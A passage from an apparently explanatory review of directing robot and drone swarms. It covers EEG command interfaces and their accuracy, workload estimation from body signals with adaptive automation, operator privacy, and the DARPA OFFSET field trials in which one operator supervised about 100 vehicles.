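This division of work makes sense because the joystick handles fast steering and EEG handles a quantity that changes slowly. But the demonstration doesn't show that EEG was better than adding a knob to the joystick. The transmitter in the body-motion study had a knob for the same purpose.

Suresh and Schwager (*Brain-Swarm Interface (BSI)*, 2016) used a commercial headset to control the size and movement of a group of three real robots and a simulated swarm of 128. Part of the signal came from eye movements, which scalp electrodes also pick up, and much more easily than thoughts. Some of the accuracy of headsets described as reading the brain may therefore come from eye movements.

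### Sixty formations from left-or-right answers

An operator can choose from a long list with only two imagined movements by answering a series of questions. Canal and colleagues put 60 formations in a fixed order, sorted first by how far left they are, then by their height in the arena, number of sides and size. The swarm takes up a formation from the middle of the list. The operator imagines moving the left hand if the formation they want comes earlier in the list, and the right hand if it comes later.

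Because the decoder makes mistakes, an answer shouldn't rule out half of the list for good. If one answer in five is wrong, then after a "later" answer the software gives the later formations 80% of the probability and the earlier ones 20%. It then sends the swarm to the formation at the new midpoint of the probability and waits for the next answer. If the first answer was wrong, the answers that follow gradually shift the probability back.

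The order is easy to learn. In an online test, 150 people used a mouse to choose which of two formations came first, and half of them were right at least 99.3% of the time. Only the study's first author used EEG, controlling ten simulated robots in 70 trials and steering real ones several times. The decoder got 21.8% of the answers wrong, and errors became more frequent as a trial went on, possibly because of fatigue. The simulated swarm still ended in exactly the right formation in 75.7% of trials, compared with the 1.7% expected from guessing.

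Choosing a formation by EEG is much slower than clicking on it, which would take the same person a second or two. Without errors, six answers are enough to pick one of 60 formations. At an error rate of 21.8%, each answer carries about 0.24 bits, so even an ideal scheme needs about 24 answers on average. At four seconds each, these take more than a minute and a half, plus the time the robots take to move between answers.

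### The systems of 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence comes from *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm*, published in August 2026. Eight people who had never used a brain–computer interface worked in five overlapping pairs to control two small, real quadcopters. One person's signal chose a movement, such as forward or up, and the other's chose a formation. Two flickering squares, which produced the most reliable signal, were reserved for safety commands such as landing. In live use, the system decoded 160 of 180 commands correctly (89%).

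This is a good result for beginners, but we can learn little from it about controlling a swarm by thought. The participants physically moved their hands and followed a fixed script. The decoder combined EEG with muscle signals, and the study doesn't separate the two well enough to show what EEG contributed. An armband or a camera can recognize a thumbs-up without EEG. Some of the commands were also for V or W formations, which two drones cannot make.

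In a demonstration in *HI-GVF* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), real ground robots had to deal with several targets but couldn't see the most dangerous one, which was behind a barrier. The operator paused the robots with a hand gesture, drew a path around the barrier by looking along it, and used EEG only to select which robot should follow the path. The selected robot's neighbours adjusted to it, so the whole group changed direction. The control was live, but the demonstration doesn't measure how often EEG selected the right robot.

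In September 2026, the start-up NeuroDoctrine showed an operator in Manchester flying three real drones with an EEG headband while his hands were in his pockets. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) reports that the company claims 98% accuracy, a delay of less than 300 milliseconds and more than 500 machines per operator, but has published no test data for any of these figures. Calibrating the headband to a new person takes about six hours. Most decoders need two to four seconds of signal, which is much longer than the claimed delay, but the company may start counting only after the software has collected that signal.

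### Accuracy on recordings and in live use

For most published accuracies, researchers recorded all the trials first, then trained the decoder on some and tested it on the rest. In live use, the decoder has to work on signals produced later, when the electrodes may have moved or the person may be tired. The person also sees the result of each command and reacts to it.

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy. Their participants pictured one of three pieces of fruit to select it for a robot arm, and imagined a hand movement to select one of two places for the arm to put it. *A Real-Time BCI for Stroke Hand Rehabilitation Using Latent EEG Features* (2025) compares the two kinds of accuracy in five healthy people who imagined opening and closing their hand. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* (2025) makes the same comparison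 for one person playing a computer game.

| Task | On recordings | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, imagined movement | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Robot arm, imagined pictures | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| Opening and closing the hand | 89.3% | 60% to 86% |
| Computer game, one person | 71% | 73% |

The drop is common, but the computer game is an exception. That result comes from just 42 live trials, and the player scored 100% when resting but only 67% when imagining a movement.

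Errors also accumulate over a task. Liu and colleagues' robot arm put the right fruit in the right place in 20.9% of attempts, compared with the 16.7% that random commands would achieve if the robot never dropped anything.

Accuracy on recordings may not show which of two systems is better. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026), muscle-signal controllers that scored lower on recordings produced steadier movements in live use. One likely reason, which also applies to EEG, is that a test on recordings counts all errors equally, while a live user can correct some errors easily and others hardly at all.

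### When the wrong order reaches every robot

When an EEG decoder steers a wheelchair, the user can feel a mistake and correct it, but a mistake in steering a swarm may reach every drone before the operator notices.

One remedy is to have the operator confirm each order several times and have the software follow the majority. If each answer is about 78% accurate, as Canal and colleagues measured, the majority of five answers is right 93% of the time, but the confirmation takes 20 seconds. With nine answers, the majority is right 97% of the time and the confirmation takes 36 seconds. These figures assume that errors are independent and don't become more frequent, but errors did become more frequent in the experiment.

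Stopping a robot by EEG is harder still, and the signal is too unreliable for halting a swarm. In *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026), people used imagined movement to start and stop a powered exoskeleton. In the last session, 65% of their attempts to start it succeeded. Once it was moving, 63% of attempts to stop it succeeded, 17% produced the wrong result and 20% ran out of time.

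The brain also produces a characteristic response when a person sees a machine make a mistake. Software could use this response to cancel the last command, but only if the operator notices the mistake. The drone system with 12 flickering commands records the response for this purpose.

Conditions outside the laboratory make these problems worse. Walking shifts the electrodes, and tense muscles in the jaw, neck and forehead add signals that overlap with those of the brain. Stress and tiredness also change the brain's rhythms. In their 2020 and 2021 experiments, the Korea University researchers told participants to sleep for more than seven hours and avoid alcohol the day before, whereas the operator of the town search might be awake for the second night in a row. *Non‑Invasive Brain‑Computer Interfaces* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists adapting to the environment and working across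 different people among the breakthroughs still needed for real-world use.

### What better signals cost

Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of the blurring. People with implants have controlled robot arms with many joints, which is beyond scalp EEG. According to AVweb's *Brain Waves Control Drones, With DARPA Tech*, the US defence research agency DARPA said a person with an implant could pilot a swarm of drones and receive signals back from them. The work grew out of research in which paralysed people flew virtual aircraft. Implants require brain surgery, which few healthy operators would accept just to send commands faster.

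DARPA therefore started its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme in 2018 to get signals of similar quality without surgery. The technology was meant for healthy soldiers, and one intended use was controlling groups of drones. The EEG systems described here are far from meeting that goal.

### Whether a few slow commands are enough

Supporters of EEG reply that a swarm doesn't need fast or detailed commands, because the robots work out the details and the operator only has to choose what the group should do next. The start-up Cerebionics applies this idea in its EEG system, which it has tested with users in Ukraine. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) argues that non-invasive systems only need to capture intent reliably and don't have to reproduce fine movements. TecnoAndroid's *Cerebionics, l’interfaccia cervello-macchina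 senza impianti* lists the system's commands as yes, no, confirm, cancel, change direction, execute and stop. If the software can't tell which command the user means, it does nothing.

The arithmetic supports part of this reply, since an operator who gives one 20-second group order every ten minutes spends only about 3% of their time giving orders. Software can also shorten the list of choices. *An Innovative Brain-Computer Interface Interaction System Based on the Large Language Model* (2025) describes a language model that creates a menu of flickering squares for the device in use, such as a choice of flight paths for a drone. With such a menu, a swarm operator could pick one of three proposed search plans in a few seconds.

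Slow commands still have to be correct, and accuracy matters more when each command directs the whole swarm for ten minutes. Doing nothing when the signal is unclear is safe if the operator meant "change direction", but dangerous if they meant "stop". The argument that a few slow commands are enough also applies to every other simple input. Seven buttons could send seven commands, and pressing one takes less than a second. With flickering squares, the operator has to look at the chosen plan anyway, so an eye tracker could register the choice without an EEG cap.

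EEG is therefore most useful to operators who cannot use their hands or voice, for example because of paralysis. Experiments so far have not shown that other operators can direct a group of robots faster or more reliably with EEG than with ordinary controls.

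## Reading the operator's workload from the body

Body sensors can also help an operator who doesn't use them to send commands. In passive biosignal monitoring, software estimates the operator's state, such as workload, and the system adjusts the demands it places on them. Suppose three drones in the town search report faults at once, and the operator's heart rate and speaking rate rise. The system could hold back minor alerts, let the other drones choose their own streets, and read the next warning aloud instead of adding it to a crowded map. It could return some of the work once the operator had time to spare.

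A wrong workload estimate does less damage than a misread command because it doesn't send the drones anywhere. But it could still lead the system to hide an alert the operator needed or take work away from someone who was coping well.

### What each signal reflects

None of these signals measures workload directly. Each responds to something that often changes with workload, but also to other things.

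| Signal | Usual change as workload rises | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Exercise, stress, heat, caffeine |
| Heart rate variability (differences in the time between beats) | Falls | Breathing, fitness, stress, poor sleep |
| Breathing | Gets faster | Talking, exercise, stress |
| Voice | Gets faster, louder or higher | Background noise, emotion |
| Posture | Shows physical effort more than mental effort | Leaning, fidgeting, walking about |
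| Pupils | Widen | Changes in light, tiredness |
| Gaze | Blinks and eye movements change with visual demand | Layout of the display, personal habits |
| EEG | Slow rhythms strengthen at the front of the head, and rhythms of 8 to 12 hertz weaken further back | Movement, muscle activity, electrical noise |
| fNIRS | More oxygen-rich blood reaches the front of the brain | Head movement, outside light, blood flow in the scalp |

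Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the forehead and measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs this light differently from oxygen-poor blood, and a busy part of the brain receives more oxygen-rich blood within a few seconds. fNIRS is therefore slower than EEG, but it locates brain activity more precisely. Hirshfield, Wickens and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence on using fNIRS to adapt automation to workload. They found only a few suitable studies of complex, realistic tasks, but in those the signal distinguished levels of workload adequately.

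Body signals can distinguish an operator's easy tasks from hard ones in the laboratory, but less reliably in realistic work. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review from 2026, describes a simulator mission with 14 experienced F-16 pilots. The pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but EEG, heart rate and skin measurements together explained only 2.2% of the variation in their ratings. The pilots' experience may be part of the reason. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots*, also from 2026, notes that heart rate variability doesn't always change in proportion to perceived workload, particularly in highly trained pilots. Workload might be just as hard to measure from body signals in trained swarm operators.

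### From a chest strap to a workload score

Jamison Heard and Julie Adams developed an algorithm that combines several signals. It estimates five components of workload: cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how it works:

1. A chest strap measures heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and posture. A headset microphone records the voice, and a separate meter measures the noise in the room.
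2. The software takes the last 30 seconds of each signal and calculates its mean, variance, slope and average gradient. If the operator's heart rate climbs steadily from 80 to 95, the mean is 87.5, the same as for a steady 87.5, but the slope shows that it is rising.
3. A separate neural network estimates each measured component. The cognitive network uses heart rate, heart rate variability and changes in noise. The physical one uses heart rate, breathing and posture. The auditory one uses changes in noise, and the speech one uses the rate, loudness and pitch of the voice.
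4. The visual component comes from a task model, which assigns a level of visual demand to each thing the operator has to do. No sensor measures it.
5. Every 5 seconds, the software adds up the components and scales the total from 0 to 100. A score of 25 or less counts as underload and 60 or more as overload.

Researchers used a task-modeling program called IMPRINT Pro to assign workload values to activities, such as 4 for speech during a conversation, and trained the networks to reproduce those values from the body signals. The score therefore estimates how demanding an analyst would expect the work to be, which may differ from how demanding the operator finds it.

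Adams and colleagues used the algorithm in the US trials with about 100 robots, where it recorded workload but did not change the operator's tasks. Their eye tracker didn't fit under the virtual-reality headset, so they used a fixed average for visual load, which can't show when the map has become too crowded. One of the two operators later judged that visual load was the largest component of their workload.

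*Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) filled this gap by estimating visual load from pupil size, blinks and eye movements in a laboratory study.

### Changing the task when workload crosses a threshold

An adaptive system repeatedly estimates the operator's state, selects a change and carries it out. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, suggests that drone surveillance systems match the change to the operator's problem. If the operator doesn't look at the target area enough, the system could highlight it. If workload stays high, it could filter the information or take over some tasks. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a language model uses a set of adaptation rules to choose the guidance a pilot receives.

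*SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) tested such a loop with 18 people supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. They had to keep a drifting marker centred with a joystick, reset faulty lights and gauges, keep two fuel tanks at the right level and answer radio requests. Each task had its own screen, and participants had to walk between screens. The 52.5-minute session alternated between underload, normal load and overload. Lights and gauges went wrong once a minute during underload and 20 times a minute during overload.

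Another neural network used the last three workload estimates to predict performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction fell below 0.70, or three workload estimates in a row showed overload, the software took over every task the person was not working on. If the prediction rose above 0.85, or three estimates in a row showed underload, the software handed them all back. Heard and colleagues required three estimates in a row so that the automation would not switch on and off every 5 seconds.

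The system could also change how it communicated. It showed an alert on the screen if the person had visual capacity to spare, and added a sound if they were neither speaking nor surrounded by noise. Otherwise, it delayed the sound by 5 seconds. It could let people answer radio requests by voice alone, without walking over to set the frequency with a mouse.

Ten people worked without any adaptation. The other eight spent half the session with both kinds of adaptation and half with only one. The table shows the results under overload.

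| | No adaptation | Automation only | Communication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Faulty lights and gauges reset in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel at the right level | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Time to answer the radio | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

People did better overall with every kind of adaptation than with none, but combining the two kinds helped less than using either alone. With the combination, people also managed the fuel tanks worse than with no adaptation. Chance could explain this order, since each of the two middle columns covers only four people. Heard and colleagues also did not report significance tests for performance.

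The overall score is hard to compare because it averages only the tasks a person is doing by hand, so it changes when the software takes over a difficult one. Heard and colleagues consider the comparison between adapted communication and no adaptation free of this problem. With adapted communication, performance rose from 0.56 to 0.72 under overload and from 0.72 to 0.83 under normal load. But the adapted version still had an advantage, because the software assumed that anyone who spoke had given the right radio and frequency.

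During overload, people with adaptation rated their own workload significantly lower than those without it, at 15.2 compared with 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30. But the two groups' NASA-TLX scores after the session were almost identical, at 60.2 and 60.0.

The published averages also suggest that the system depended heavily on the task model. Without adaptation, the four measured components added up to 22.4 points under overload, while the overall estimate was 44.0. The remaining 21.7 points must be the visual component. With adaptation, the measured components fell to 18.1, but the remainder stayed at 21.6, as expected if it comes from the task and not from the person. The remainder also accounts for about 10 of the 15 points the estimate gained between normal load and overload. The system may therefore have detected overload largely because it had information about how demanding the task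 was, which nobody could specify in advance in a real search.

### Brain signals in the loop

*Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposed a swarm display that would simplify itself when fNIRS showed a high workload, but tested only the measurement. The only participant, one of the researchers, wore 11 light sources and 7 detectors over the front of the head. The participant first matched single drones to single tasks, then used a heat map to assign clusters of drones to clusters of tasks.

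The recording showed a trend towards more activity in a part of the left frontal lobe involved in working memory and decisions. The researchers conclude that both ways of controlling the swarm require mental effort. They set out to find which requires more, but they don't report an answer. The display did not adapt during the test, so the study provides no evidence that an adaptive display improves performance.

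van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, did test a complete loop, using EEG to adjust flight training. They had trained a classifier on six novice military pilots, and it distinguished low from high workload with 78% accuracy on data from those six. In the new experiment, 15 Dutch air force pilots flew two-minute exercises at five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each exercise, the next became one level harder if the classifier reported low workload and one level easier if it reported high workload.

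Each pilot also flew a series that went from the easiest level to the hardest. The adaptive series made no significant difference to flight performance, workload or engagement. The system had only four chances to adjust the difficulty across the five exercises, and the results don't show how often it estimated the new pilots' workload correctly. Fifteen people would also be too few to detect a small benefit.

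Adapting assistance to the operator's emotional state may reduce frustration without reducing workload. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people steered two robot arms with assistance that adapted in this way. In the first of three tasks, they reported fewer negative feelings than people whose assistance didn't respond to emotion, and they felt no less in control. But they rated their mental workload at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for people without assistance, probably because they had to learn how the assistance behaved.

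Many recent swarm studies use body signals only to evaluate an interface. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Both stayed comparatively stable during tasks that needed little from the operator.

### Mistaking stress for physical effort

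The field trials showed that stress can be mistaken for physical workload. On the day visitors came to watch, the operator on duty rated their stress at 83.5 out of 100. The algorithm produced very high estimates of physical workload, including 61.3 as the mission began and 51.7 twenty minutes later. Adams and colleagues knew the operator had not been active enough to explain these values. Two of the three signals behind the physical estimate, heart rate and breathing rate, rise with stress. The cognitive estimate seemed less affected.

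If an adaptive system had acted on those estimates, it might have replaced hand controls with speech to reduce the operator's physical effort. A nervous operator would then have had to learn a new control method in front of an audience.

In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) argues that detecting a change in an operator doesn't establish what the change means or whether the automation should step in. Vogl, who works at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, proposes separate checks on signal quality, the operator's baseline, the inferred state and the predicted risk before a system changes anything. The proposal is conceptual, and he has not tested it.

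### Other people and other settings

Software that reads workload from brain signals, like software that reads EEG commands, needs calibrating to each person, which Abioye and colleagues consider often impractical outside a laboratory. Voices also differ from person to person. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) tested an improved version of the speech component on 30 people who supervised a simulated aircraft and 18 who worked beside a robot in a disaster exercise, and compared its estimates with the task model's. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average workload.

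| Training data | Test data | Error, all data | Error, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Same people, another day | 279% | 49% |
| 29 of the 30 supervisors | The supervisor left out | 330% | 25% |
| People beside a robot | Supervisors | 302% | 40% |
| Supervisors | People beside a robot | 214% | 61% |

With all the data, the estimates were wrong by more than twice the average workload, and their correlation with the task model was below 0.1 in every test. Part of the error came from the model, which assumed that people answered the radio on cue. Fortune and colleagues therefore also looked at only the moments when the model and the voice detector agreed on whether the person was speaking. The errors were much smaller, but this selection also removes the moments when the voice detector was wrong.

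The error in the selected data was even smaller for new people than for familiar ones, so these data can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost on a new operator. The researchers had aimed for an error below 5%, and none of the overall results came close.

### Switching at a bad moment

A workload estimate averaged over the last 30 seconds always lags behind the operator's actual workload. If the town search operator's workload jumps from 40 to 70, the average reaches the overload threshold after 20 seconds, and the third overload estimate comes 10 seconds later. The automation would therefore take over just as a 30-second busy spell ends.

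Once the automation has lowered the operator's workload, the workload estimates fall and the software may hand the tasks back, which raises the workload again. Heard and colleagues warn that frequent switching can add to workload, because the operator has to keep checking who is doing what. But a system that decided only once every five minutes whether to reassign tasks could leave the operator overloaded for that long.

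Hunt and colleagues' flock experiment suggests another way the loop could fail. If an operator's workload stays high for a while after the flock loses two drones, a system that removed two drones to help might respond to the high workload by removing more. Steady workload may also be the wrong goal. Hunt and colleagues cite a drone-control experiment in which people performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

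Predicting workload would give the system more time. Giolando and Adams had 64 people do a similar set of aircraft tasks and tried to predict their workload from the previous few minutes of estimates. Predictions based on four minutes of history from all the components correlated with the task model's values at 0.70 one minute ahead and 0.62 four minutes ahead. Assuming that workload would stay the same gave correlations of 0.54 and 0.14.

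However, the experiment changed the workload every 7.5 minutes, in one of three fixed orders. The four-minute predictions were poor with two minutes of history (0.33) but improved sharply with four minutes. The network may therefore have learned part of the timetable, which a real emergency would not have. Giolando and Adams also did not test whether acting on the predictions improves performance.

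Even a well-timed switch to automation can slow the operator down if the automation then fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study of conflict detection, people took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts the software had missed if it had been doing more of the work. The extra automation did not significantly reduce their workload. In the town search, an operator who gets ten drones back from the automation needs to know which ones it was about to redirect.

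### Who sees the recordings

A heart-rate record that shows overload can also show illness, a sleepless night or fear. Abioye and colleagues studied only one member of their own team because privacy concerns complicate ethics approval for recording brain signals. Operators who expect a superior to read the record might worry about losing their job if they are often overloaded, and might wear the sensor loosely or leave it off.

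There is little direct evidence of how operators feel about this. After van Weelden and colleagues explained the two training systems, their pilots preferred the one that read their brain activity. But people who agree to be recorded for research might not accept a recording that their employer keeps.

A designer can limit what the system stores. Heard and colleagues' loop needs only the last 30 seconds of signals and the last three estimates, so it could delete everything older and never send the raw signals to anyone else. But calibrating the software to one operator requires storing recordings of that operator, so the operator gives up some privacy for better accuracy.

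The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer could monitor a drone operator for tiredness but would need a medical or safety reason to monitor them for frustration. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so the ban does not protect military swarm operators.

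## What field tests and working systems show

The strongest evidence about one person directing a large group of real robots comes from field trials with about 100 of them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran these trials in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots, but their data support this only for operators with prepared plans, a ground crew and years of experience with the system.

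### The swarm and the mock town

Two teams built complete systems for OFFSET. Adams's team, CCAST, planned to bring 250 vehicles to the last exercise. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that it ended up with 183, of which 139 were small drones and 44 were ground robots. The vehicles were commercial models that cost up to $3,900 each and had different cameras and computers. The team could also add virtual vehicles, which took the same commands as the real ones.

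The task was to search a mock town that the US Army uses for training. Printed tags on walls, roofs and boxes stood for entrances, clues, hazards and people. Vehicles found these by reading the tags with their cameras. Some tags came with a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a vehicle. A disabled drone flew back to the launch area, where a person walked around with another Bluetooth device and revived it.

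Each vehicle reported its position over a mobile phone network to a central program called the dispatcher, which passed on the operator's commands and told each vehicle where the others were. The vehicles then planned their own routes and steered themselves. A vehicle lost contact when a building came between it and the network's base station.

### The view from the headset

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in an upstairs room and could hear the drones take off but not see them. A virtual-reality headset displayed the Immersive Interactive Interface (I3), which showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The operator turned, enlarged and moved the model with the left hand, and selected vehicles and opened menus with the right. A flat map would have worked poorly because many tags were on the sides of buildings.

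I3 gave all vehicles on the same tactic the same shade, so the operator saw groups first. Pointing at a single vehicle brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route. A panel on the operator's left listed the tactics in progress, and one on the right listed hazards and other finds. I3 always showed the number of available vehicles of each type. Sounds announced important finds and disabled vehicles, and a synthetic voice reported any tactic that failed.

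The software showed an icon for each tag it recognised and hid the less relevant icons. It did not show live video, which the team had found of little use outdoors in earlier exercises. The pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them and vehicles kept losing contact.

Cold weather had made the hand controllers unreliable in an earlier exercise. At Fort Campbell, the operators warmed the controllers inside their clothes or with hand warmers.

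### Plans, tactics and the choice of vehicles

Much of the work of directing the swarm happened before the mission, when the team wrote a plan and tested it in a simulator. The plan was a tree of tactics. Some began at the start, some began when others had finished, and some waited until the operator pressed a virtual red button. Most plans had a separate button for each part of the town, which reduced the risk of collisions between drones heading to different parts. The swarm gathered information in the first phase and acted on it in later ones.

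Surveying a building, one of the most common tactics, took five drones. Four searched the sides and the fifth, with a camera pointing down, searched the roof. The drones climbed to randomly assigned heights between 25 and 50 metres, flew to the building, and came down to as little as 5 metres above the ground to read the tags. Then they flew home by themselves.

The operator also had three ways to order tactics that were not in the plan. They could choose the tactic and every vehicle by hand, point at a building or vehicle to have part of the order filled in for them to check, or start the tactic immediately with its default settings. If the operator named no vehicles, the dispatcher picked the nearest free ones with the right equipment.

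When the dispatcher picks the drones automatically, surveying ten buildings takes ten orders. Otherwise the operator has to pick 50 drones, checking the camera and battery of each. Both operators said that picking vehicles by hand raised their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". They could not attend to anything else while doing it.

Operators sometimes had to go through the drones one at a time, because the dispatcher treated real and virtual drones alike. On one shift, the operator had orders to launch only virtual drones while people were working in the launch area. Launching a real one by mistake could have hurt someone, so the operator handled each drone individually, and later described feeling "red lined" in such situations.

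The prepared plans were less work, but the operator had no real means of changing them during the mission. The operator could decide when to start each part, but had to deal with anything unexpected by ordering new tactics. One operator said that starting a plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, because a single wrong signal could have very bad consequences.

### Three percent of the time in overload

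The team completed 20 shifts at Fort Campbell and recorded workload in 12 of them, with two operators taking turns. The software estimated the operator's workload every 5 seconds from body signals, sound and a task model. It classed 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) as overload, or about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. The software never detected underload.

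One operator accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates. Overload made up about 5% of that operator's estimates, compared with 1.7% of the other's. The same operator also worked the most stressful shift and the one with the worst technical failures, so the difference may come from the shifts rather than the people.

The 3.1% is an average over 12 shifts with very different conditions, so it doesn't measure what it is like to direct 100 robots when most of them are moving. Because of rain, four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. Two others had just 31 and 27 real vehicles and no virtual ones. During several shifts, the operator also spent long periods waiting for the network to restart.

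The operators themselves felt less loaded than the software estimated. Their own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

### The visitors' day

The shift on 16 November is a better example of a busy swarm. The team planned to launch all 91 working vehicles (81 drones and 10 ground robots) as soon as the mission began, and to keep as many as possible moving while invited visitors watched. In the roughly 35 minutes the visitors stayed, the operator sent out 74 different vehicles, many of them more than once.

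| | Visitors watching | After they left |
|---|---|---|
| Workload estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Estimates in overload | 70 (16.2%) | 57 (4.7%) |
| Average workload, from 0 to 100 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Longest spell of overload | 2 min 10 s | 3 min 35 s |

The mission plan started eight tactics at 10:00, and vehicles soon began to block each other. Brown and Adams explain that this was likely because the vehicles needed wide spacing in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately kept small. GPS positions could be wrong by 5 metres, more than ten times the width of a drone, so the team placed the vehicles 5 metres apart. At that spacing, 91 vehicles need roughly 2,300 square metres. A drone that could not find a clear route had to hover while it looked for another, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

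More vehicles make this worse. In an earlier study that Brown and Adams review, adding robots at first raised the group's total output but lowered the output per robot. Beyond a certain size, the total fell too. One remedy is to give a drone several buildings to survey in a row, so it crosses the launch area less often.

The operator would normally have given the vehicles time to resolve the blockages themselves but, with visitors watching, stepped in early and ordered new tactics to spread the swarm over the town. Preparing these orders raised the workload estimates within the first five minutes. The longest spell of overload the visitors saw came between 10:20 and 10:25, when the operator sent out larger groups, which caused more blockages. Leaving the swarm alone for longer might have worked better, as in the experiments on neglect benevolence, but nobody tried the same launch both ways.

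Uncertainty about the vehicles was the other main cause. The highest estimate of the day, 70.2, came at 10:07, when the operator was trying to find out whether the drones over the launch area were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their work or been disabled. The 3 minutes and 35 seconds of overload began at 10:43, after the visitors had left. The operator was then working out how many vehicles were still active, how many had been disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. With a running count of vehicles by their reason for returning, the operator might have been able to answer most of these questions at a glance.

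Some of this overload may not have been real, because stress can raise the software's estimate of physical workload. That estimate reached 62.8 at 10:43, which Adams and colleagues attribute to stress and fatigue.

### When the network failed

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and had more to do with technical failures than with the size of the swarm. The mobile network kept failing, and each time it was restarted, the team also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. At 12:45, the team switched to 30 virtual vehicles, but the system still did not work properly. The operator spent 4 minutes and 15 seconds in overload while trying to give orders to this small virtual swarm.

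The real vehicles flew later in that shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. Drones of one model began to crash, probably because of the wind. Colleagues were asking the operator to order the other drones of that model home, but the operator had stopped receiving position reports and could not do so until the reports came back.

On another occasion, the reports arrived at least half a minute late. The operator kept giving orders, knowing that neither I3 nor the dispatcher had accurate positions for the vehicles.

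### How far the claim of 100 robots holds

After the visitors left on 16 November, the team added 30 virtual vehicles, and the operator deployed 103 different vehicles. Since there were only 91 real vehicles, at least 12 of the 103 were virtual. They were not all out at the same time, because the drones had to keep landing for new batteries.

On 17 November, one operator was supposed to launch 118 real vehicles, but the network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground. The next day, the team put 140 real vehicles, its largest number, in the launch area, but two operators shared them. Together they deployed 110 different vehicles, some of them virtual. None of the recorded shifts therefore shows one person with 100 real vehicles in action at once.

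Oregon State University's September 2024 announcement, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed at once. The team owned 183 physical vehicles, so that figure must include virtual ones.

The operator also had help from a crew that changed the batteries by hand, and from other people who revived disabled drones, watched for safety in the field and ran the dispatcher. Keeping 81 drones in the air without a break would take between 243 and 486 battery changes an hour. The real number was lower because the drones spent much of the time on the ground, but the work still grew with every drone added. Software that lets one operator direct twice as many drones doesn't halve this crew.

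Colleagues also made some of the operator's decisions. A team member told the operator which plans and tactics to start, and the operator checked that the launch area was clear before starting them. But both operators said talking to colleagues raised their workload, particularly when one person kept switching between asking for information and asking for new orders.

Both operators had worked on the project since 2017, had helped develop the system and used I3 for three to eight hours a week. They also played video games regularly. Adams and colleagues say that operators need training, but the exercise can't show how much a newcomer would need. Both operators still got tired. On the visitors' day, the operator's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours, and they doubted they could stand for much longer than three hours.

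The printed tags made the search easier than a real one, because the vehicles' software could recognise them reliably. In the town search, a camera might report a bundle of clothes as an injured person, and someone would have to check the picture. Adams and colleagues expect that such errors could raise the operator's workload, but they can't say by how much.

The workload model is another weakness, because the team trained it on people who each supervised a single simulated aircraft and took the value for visual workload from the same task. Changes within a shift are therefore more informative than the exact share of estimates above the overload line. The operators got through their missions without long spells of overload, but Adams and colleagues do not report how many tags the swarm found or missed, so we don't know how well the operators searched. They also did not compare the large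 swarm with a smaller one.

In the exercise, one trained person used a few commands to send out 74 real vehicles of several kinds in 35 minutes, then kept redirecting them among real buildings over an unreliable network. No laboratory study in this field comes close to those conditions.

### 174 vehicles and five jobs

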